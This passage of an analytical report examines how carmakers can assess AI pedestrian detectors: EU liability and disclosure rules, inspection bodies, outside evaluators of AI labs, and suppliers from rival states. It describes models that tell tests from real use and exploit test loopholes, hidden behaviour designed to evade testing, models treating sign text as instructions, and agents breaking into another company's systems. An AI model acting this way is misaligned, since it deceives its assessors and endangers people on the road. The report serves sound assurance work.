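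However, their account predates the July amendments, which moved machinery to Section B alongside cars. The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy, quality management and incident reporting, but they need not reflect Article 25 or Annex VII. Unless the Commission goes further than it must, robot makers will have no legal claim to a supplier's information, and notified bodies will not get the explicit right to training data that they would have had. Annex VII will still apply to products that stayed in Section A, such as many medical devices.

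Locherer and colleagues also warn that a network could memorise a published catalogue of tests, such as whether a sensor detects a black cylinder. They suggest the certifying body could assemble its own representative data and keep it secret from the developer, as a carmaker should with its test images.

### A claim over the pedestrian detector

The strongest disclosure rules apply only after somebody has been hurt. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A car that first went on sale before that date stays under the old directive, even if identical cars go on sale later.

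Suppose that in 2028 a car with the detector hits a woman in a dark coat at dusk in heavy rain. The driver was looking at the navigation screen, and the car never braked. She can claim against the carmaker, the supplier or both, because the directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the car. She has to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injuries, but not that either company was careless. If an insurer has already paid her, it may bring the claim in her place.

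A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, the court also has to consider any failure to prevent it. One missed pedestrian probably isn't enough to show a defect, since no reasonable person expects an emergency brake to work every time. Missing more than half the people in dark coats on rainy evenings would be much stronger evidence, and a warning in the manual would not make such a detector safe.

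The woman first has to make her claim plausible. A recording that shows the detector first reported her at 8 metres would probably be enough. At her request, the court then orders the carmaker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the track tests in which an earlier version of the detector did badly under these conditions, and the carmaker's reasons for believing that retraining had solved the problem. If the carmaker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective unless the carmaker proves otherwise.

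**Disclosure by the supplier.** The carmaker can't disclose training records it never had. If the woman has sued the supplier too, the supplier must disclose its own evidence or face the same presumption. Secrecy doesn't give the supplier a blanket excuse to withhold evidence, but the court has to weigh trade secrets when it decides how much disclosure is proportionate. It can also limit who sees the documents, restrict who attends the hearing, or allow redacted copies.

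She would be wise to sue both companies, because the directive leaves it to national law whether third parties must disclose evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany's new act lets courts order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers. But a third party may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and the court does not then presume a defect. A supplier in Germany therefore faces much less risk if it is not a defendant.

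Even with all the documents, the injured person may be unable to explain why a neural network failed to detect her. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injuries, is likely, and the court will then presume it. In the directive's recitals, the European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says she need not explain how the AI system works. An opaque model therefore makes her claim easier to win, though the companies can still rebut the presumption.

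A component manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the supplier's safety manual stated the detector's 40-pixel limit and the carmaker fitted the wider lens anyway, the supplier could blame the car's design. That defence would be much weaker if the manual left the limit out. When the carmaker asks for the product's known limits, it can therefore point out that disclosing them would give the supplier the best evidence in its own favour.

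The carmaker can't avoid liability by showing that the supplier told it nothing. The law allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the carmaker knew. A few hundred scenes on a test track would have exposed this weakness. The carmaker also can't argue that the detector was fine when the car left the factory if a later update under the carmaker's control caused the problem.

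**Payment.** If the court finds both companies liable and awards €900,000, the woman can collect the whole sum from either. The carmaker can then try to recover a share from the supplier under national law, unless it has agreed to waive that right and the supplier was a small enterprise (roughly, fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets) when it put the software on the market. No contract between the companies can reduce what they owe her.

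Claims generally expire ten years after the car reaches the market, and an update that substantially modifies the car can start a new period. A supplier that releases a version every three months will produce 40 in ten years. The carmaker's contract should require the supplier to keep the training and test records of each version, or to deposit them with a trustee.

The outcome will also vary between countries, because the directive takes effect through national laws. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares the national bills as of its August 2026 update. Under Denmark's bill, a court could order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, such as a table of misses by lighting condition. Under Finland's, a court could order the company only to present existing evidence in a certain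 way, and couldn't enforce the order with a fine. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Who sees what, and when

| Rule | Who gets access | To what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Buyer | Whatever it needs to comply, by written agreement | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
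| AI Act, Article 53 | Company that builds on a general-purpose model | Annex XII documentation | Before sale, already in force |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified body | Data sets; the model as a last resort | Before sale, mostly from August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Notified body | Technical documentation | Before sale, from January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | National authority | Source code or programming logic, for stated reasons | On request, from January 2027 |
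| UN vehicle approval | Technical service and approval authority | Safety documentation; confidential analyses by inspection | Before sale |
| US vehicle law | NHTSA | Records relevant to an investigation | After sale |
| Product Liability Directive | Court and claimant | Relevant evidence that the defendant holds | After harm |

Only the first two rows give anything to a buyer, and neither covers a carmaker that buys a single-purpose detector. The carmaker could still copy the list in Article 25(2) into its contract: documentation, known limitations, failure modes and access for testing. A supplier that also sells to makers of traffic lights will have to prepare much of the same material by December 2027 anyway, so it can hardly call the request unreasonable.

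## Assess components from competing AI developers

A carmaker with no legal right to its supplier's records gets only what the supplier is willing to share, and companies share less when a competitor might benefit. A supplier may compete with another supplier, the buyer or the assessor, or it may answer to a government hostile to the buyer's. Different precautions help in each case.

### Three kinds of rivalry

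Two suppliers competing for the same carmaker's business worry mostly about each other. Each will open its training records to an assessor only if nothing reaches the other, and each has a reason to hide weak results, because the other would use them in its sales presentation. An assessor can resolve most of these concerns by signing a confidentiality agreement. Competition also helps the carmaker, which can test both suppliers' pedestrian detectors on the same secret recordings before choosing one. The losing supplier will also be willing to explain where the winner's product fails. The carmaker should use those claims only to choose tests, since a competitor has no reason to mention the product's successes. It also shouldn't assume that competing detectors miss different pedestrians, because competing developers' models often make the same errors.

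A secrecy agreement protects the supplier less well when the reader is a competitor. If the carmaker is developing its own detector, its engineers could learn from the supplier's labelling instructions which cases are hard, and they would still know this after returning every document. The supplier may also doubt the carmaker's verdict, because the carmaker gains if an outside product fails. Both problems become much smaller if an independent assessor reads the documents and reports only the conclusion.

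Even if a supplier in a rival state is honest and makes an excellent detector, its government may be able to order it to change a later version or hand over images from customers' cars, and no contract with the carmaker will override that order. Better test results for the current version don't address the risk that a later one will be altered.

### NVIDIA's inspection laboratory

NVIDIA sells computers for cars and robots, as well as its own driving software. It also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which inspects other companies' products. NVIDIA named the camera supplier Ficosa and the sensor maker Omnivision among the lab's first members. Bosch has since joined, according to MarkLines' *Bosch joins NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab*. Bosch develops complete driver-assistance systems, so some of its products may compete with NVIDIA's software.

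The lab's formal status is more modest than its publicity suggests. ANAB, an American board that checks whether inspection bodies are competent, lists it in the *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) as a "Type C (second party)" body under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. Type A inspectors are independent of everyone involved, while a Type C company inspects for others but also makes, supplies or uses the kind of product it inspects. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020) explains that the main Type A requirements are all-or-nothing, so a company must end its conflicts of interest, not just manage them carefully, to move from Type C to Type A.

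The 2026 edition of the standard is more explicit about competitors. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a Type A body may not belong to a company that makes the inspected items "or similar competitive items". All other bodies now count as "non-A" and need these safeguards:

- The company separates responsibility for inspection from its other activities.
- Nobody designs and inspects the same item, unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it and the results don't suffer.
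- The body promises confidentiality in a legally enforceable form, and tells the client in advance what it intends to publish.
- Inspectors' pay doesn't depend on the results.

The rule against designing and inspecting the same item wouldn't stop an engineer who works on NVIDIA's own detector from inspecting a competitor's. Only the more general rule on separating responsibilities could prevent that. So a supplier should ask for the inspectors' names and other duties before it sends anything.

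The lab's checks are also limited in scope. Under its accreditation, it reviews documents against NVIDIA's safety manuals and a long list of standards, including ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN rule on emergency braking. NVIDIA says the lab focuses on whether partners have correctly integrated NVIDIA's own components. The lab's report can then support certification by another organisation. NVIDIA (2026) names six certification companies, including TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and SGS, that recognise the lab as part of their process.

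ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) uses the phrase "independent assurance" in its headline. ANAB is independent of NVIDIA and has checked that the lab works competently and impartially, but the lab is part of NVIDIA. It may be tempted to find fault with a competitor's product, but also to approve a customer's, since every approved product that runs on NVIDIA's chips helps sell those chips.

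A certificate from the lab gives the carmaker good evidence that the detector's supplier followed the chip's manual, because nobody knows the chip better than NVIDIA, but no evidence of how many pedestrians the detector misses. The supplier can sensibly give the lab its integration documents and keep its data specification and list of weaknesses for an assessor that has no products of its own to sell. The lab's accreditation expires on 2 January 2027, so a buyer should check that NVIDIA has renewed it and which inspections the renewal covers.

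Competitors can still be useful assessors. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic found worrying behaviour in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while two others did about as well as Anthropic's own. The exercise did not include GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of the terms of use. Rivals can therefore assess each other even during a dispute, at least when they are testing behaviour and don't need training records. Each company had the skill and motive to find faults, but each also knew that the other was about to publish on its models, which may have made both less critical.

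### When a supplier deceives

The safety standards mostly assume that a supplier may make mistakes but does not deceive. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 divide failures into random ones, such as a worn-out part, and systematic ones, such as a design error. A product deliberately designed to behave well only during tests fits neither group. Assessors notice missing or contradictory evidence, and British nuclear inspectors require checks by people independent of the supplier. Still, most of the evidence in a typical safety case comes from the company selling the product.

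Statistical testing also assumes that the detector behaves the same way in tests as in use. Under that assumption, 30,000 encounters without a miss support the claim that its miss rate is below one in 10,000. If the detector can recognise a test, those encounters show only how it behaves during tests.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years with software that weakened the emissions controls outside the test. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. The researchers connected a portable analyser in each car to its exhaust. On most routes, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed mostly within the limit, which made it unlikely that the instrument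 was wrong or that no diesel could comply.

California's regulator tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory and both passed, so their high emissions on the road probably didn't have an innocent cause, such as a broken catalyst. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the software in a recall. The regulator measured again on the road, and emissions were still too high. In September 2015, while American regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

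The researchers exposed the difference without seeing the code, by measuring the cars in conditions that the software treated as ordinary driving. The European Union has since made road measurements part of the approval of new cars. Volkswagen made the finished cars, so here the integrator deceived the regulator, but a supplier could deceive an integrator in the same way.

A carmaker can use the same method. If its detector has passed the test on the 30,000 recorded encounters, the carmaker can fit lidars to some cars in ordinary use and collect another 10,000 encounters. A detector that just meets the limit would miss about one person in those 10,000 encounters. It would miss five or more by chance in only about one in 270 sets of 10,000 encounters, so that many misses would most likely mean that real roads are harder than the recordings.

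To check whether harder road conditions caused the misses, the carmaker can replay the images from those encounters on the test bench, with the same speed, steering and clock signals. If the conditions were the cause, the detector would miss the same people again. If it now finds them, some difference between the car and the bench has changed its behaviour. The cause could be a fault in the car's wiring or timing, or software that detects when it is on a bench.

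This works for misbehaviour as frequent as Volkswagen's, which affected nearly all ordinary driving. But a model can also contain hidden behaviour designed so that testing will not find it. The carmaker's only protections against that are knowing who made the model and using a design that limits the harm.

### A general-purpose model as the detector

Suppose the carmaker replaces the pedestrian detector with a general-purpose AI model that runs on its developer's servers. The carmaker sends the model each camera image and instructs it to list every person and their position.

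The carmaker's hazard analysis stays almost the same because it concerns the car, and the requirement on false braking is still ASIL C. But the developer can't do any part of this analysis, because it doesn't know that one customer has connected its model to a brake while another uses it to summarise contracts. It also couldn't easily sell the model as a safety element out of context, because it would have to assume a function and an operating domain, and its customers have thousands of each.

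The table of output failures also needs new rows for failures that a specialised detector does not have, because it lacks the abilities that cause them. The model may reply with a sentence instead of a list, or refuse to describe people. Because it can read, it may also treat the words on an advertising board as an instruction.

Analysing the model's limits is harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, found that leading systems could answer expert questions in mathematics and science yet struggled to count objects in an image or reason about physical space. The weaknesses change with each release, but the unevenness is a lasting problem for testers. The carmaker therefore still needs to test the model on easy scenes, even if it succeeds on difficult ones. A model that names every car model in a photograph may still miss a child in it, although we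 could reasonably assume that a person with the same skill would notice the child.

The review also found that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A component could therefore perform better in tests than in use, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, without anyone having intended it. There is no particular reason to think that a model asked only to list pedestrians would behave worse on a real road, but a carmaker that relies on 30,000 failure-free test encounters has to be able to argue that it doesn't.

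The developer can change the model at any time. New weights, a new safety filter or a different hidden instruction may each alter the answers, and the carmaker might learn of the change only from the model's misses. The count of clean encounters restarts after every change. The brake would also depend on a mobile connection, and at 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres during a one-second delay.

A carmaker may still be able to use the model, because nobody has to certify everything it can do. The carmaker can give it one narrow function, freeze one version, and add an independent monitor. A short conventional program can reject any reply that isn't a valid list. If the developer licenses a copy or has published the weights, the model can run in the car, where its hash stays the same until the carmaker approves a new version. The carmaker can assign the ASIL C requirement to a radar that has to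 confirm each person before the car brakes hard.

| Difficulty | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't know the function | The carmaker fixes the task, the output format and the operating domain | Unused abilities, such as reading signs, can still affect the answer |
| Nobody can list the limits in advance | Tests across the grid of light, rain, clothing and posture | No data specification to show which conditions are rare in training |
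| The model may recognise tests | Recordings from ordinary driving, replayed with all the car's signals | Behaviour that appears only in very rare situations |
| Versions change remotely | A frozen copy in the car | The developer's improvements arrive only after new tests |
| A wrong answer can apply the brakes | A radar confirms each detection | People whom the model misses |

The reply is largely right. With these restrictions, the general-purpose model becomes another sealed detector, and the carmaker can test it in the same way. But the carmaker still can't get evidence about the training. The developer of a specialised detector may be able to count its pictures of wheelchair users, but the developer of a general-purpose model probably has no such count. The documentation that the AI Act requires wouldn't make up for this, since it includes no error rates. The training data also probably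 includes public collections of street scenes, so the carmaker should trust only results from its own new recordings.

That leaves the carmaker with a component that has less documentation than a specialised detector and needs a more powerful computer. The carmaker may benefit more from using a general-purpose model during development, which corresponds to the B levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469. For example, the model could search the supplier's training images for people the labellers missed. A mistake there leaves one bad label in a large set, and the carmaker still tests the finished detector on images that people have checked.

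### Levels of assurance for AI developers

Much of the remaining doubt concerns the developer, and a new kind of audit tries to address it. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine a whole AI company, including its internal use of models, its security and the way it makes safety decisions. They grade such audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 was the best that existing practice offered in January 2026, when they published. They recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models.
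- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at the company more broadly. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

AALs are different from integrity levels, though a purchasing department could easily confuse the two. An AAL measures how much confidence an audit provides and isn't tied to any safety function. An AAL-2 audit of a model's developer would therefore not make the model suitable for an ASIL B requirement or any other.

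Removing the assumption that an AI developer is honest from a safety case would require an audit at the top level, AAL-4, which nobody can carry out yet. A carmaker that uses a large developer's model therefore has to trust the developer to some degree, however much it pays for inspection.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access during 2026. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a secrecy agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In October, Anthropic began to give METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so the company lets outsiders study it and report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced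 agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The terms differ a good deal. The terms for METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The others come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

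| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redaction of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
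| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Redaction of non-public information; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, published earlier the same day, reported that METR would have to leave the architecture and the other excluded items out of its publications. The difference matters because an assessor can still weigh evidence that it is not allowed to publish. Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

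METR will also carry out two assessments at OpenAI, and the fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consultancy than to an audit.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics argue that the agreements fall short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen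 the relationships. Transluce also writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should let readers judge how much the limits mattered.

The amount of material may be as serious an obstacle as the limits on access. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes an investigation held after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI. Three outside researchers spent six days on site and had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The assessors of the Moore Industries temperature transmitter also spent only days on site, but they had much less to examine because the device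 measured one temperature.

METR and Apollo Research do a different job from a functional safety assessor at a company such as TÜV SÜD. The TÜV assessor starts from a stated function and a published standard, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The client usually keeps the report confidential. METR and Apollo Research test whether a model might deceive people or undermine its developer's control. They publish their findings, but they have no standard with a pass mark, and a carmaker couldn't learn from their reports how often a model misses a pedestrian at dusk.

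Outside assessors of AI developers, such as Transluce, have less leverage than functional safety assessors. If a supplier refuses to show its label checks, a TÜV assessor can refuse the certificate, and the supplier may lose the sale. If OpenAI turns down a request from Transluce, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can tell the public, but it has no certificate to withhold. Transluce does, however, depend less on money from the company it assesses. Companies normally pay for their own functional safety assessments, whereas Transluce accepts nothing from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space.

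A carmaker that builds a general-purpose model into a safety function could use both kinds of report. The functional safety assessor can judge the detector in its narrow role. An evaluator's report can support the assumption that the developer hasn't concealed anything important, which the assessor would otherwise take largely on trust. The carmaker should check that the evaluator examined the version it is buying, since Transluce, for example, may publish results only on released models.

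### Suppliers and rival states

Governments have dealt with suppliers from rival states mainly by excluding them. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule on connected vehicles, which include nearly all new cars. From model year 2027, carmakers may not knowingly sell cars in the United States whose software for external communications or automated driving comes from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. A ban on communications hardware follows in model year 2030.

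The rule depends on who the supplier is, so a Chinese company can't avoid it with better test results or by opening its code to an assessor. The only exception is if the department grants a carmaker a specific authorisation. This approach makes sense for a component that somebody might later turn against its users, but would be strange if the only concern were that it might be faulty.

The rule counts software as automated driving only if the system can do all the driving for a sustained period. That includes a driverless taxi but not an emergency brake in a car with an attentive driver. A carmaker could therefore apparently buy a Chinese pedestrian detector for the brake but not for the taxi, even though someone could also misuse the brake to stop thousands of cars at once.

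The department also made an exception that lets carmakers keep using software that a Chinese or Russian company finished before 17 March 2026, provided that no such company maintains or alters it afterwards. This suggests that the department is more concerned about who can still change the code than about what is already in it.

The US government has since applied similar reasoning to an American company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute in which the company sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full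 court to rehear the case. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A supplier that can change a component after delivery has power over the finished product, whatever its nationality or intentions. This is true whether or not the Pentagon treated Anthropic fairly. A carmaker can remove most of that power by holding the digital key that authorises updates. The supplier then delivers each new version to the carmaker, and the cars reject any file the carmaker hasn't signed.

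This means the supplier can no longer repair a dangerous fault overnight. The carmaker has to be able to test and sign an urgent correction within days, and to switch off automatic braking in the meantime if the fault is serious enough. Holding the key also does not remove behaviour that was in the model before the carmaker froze it.
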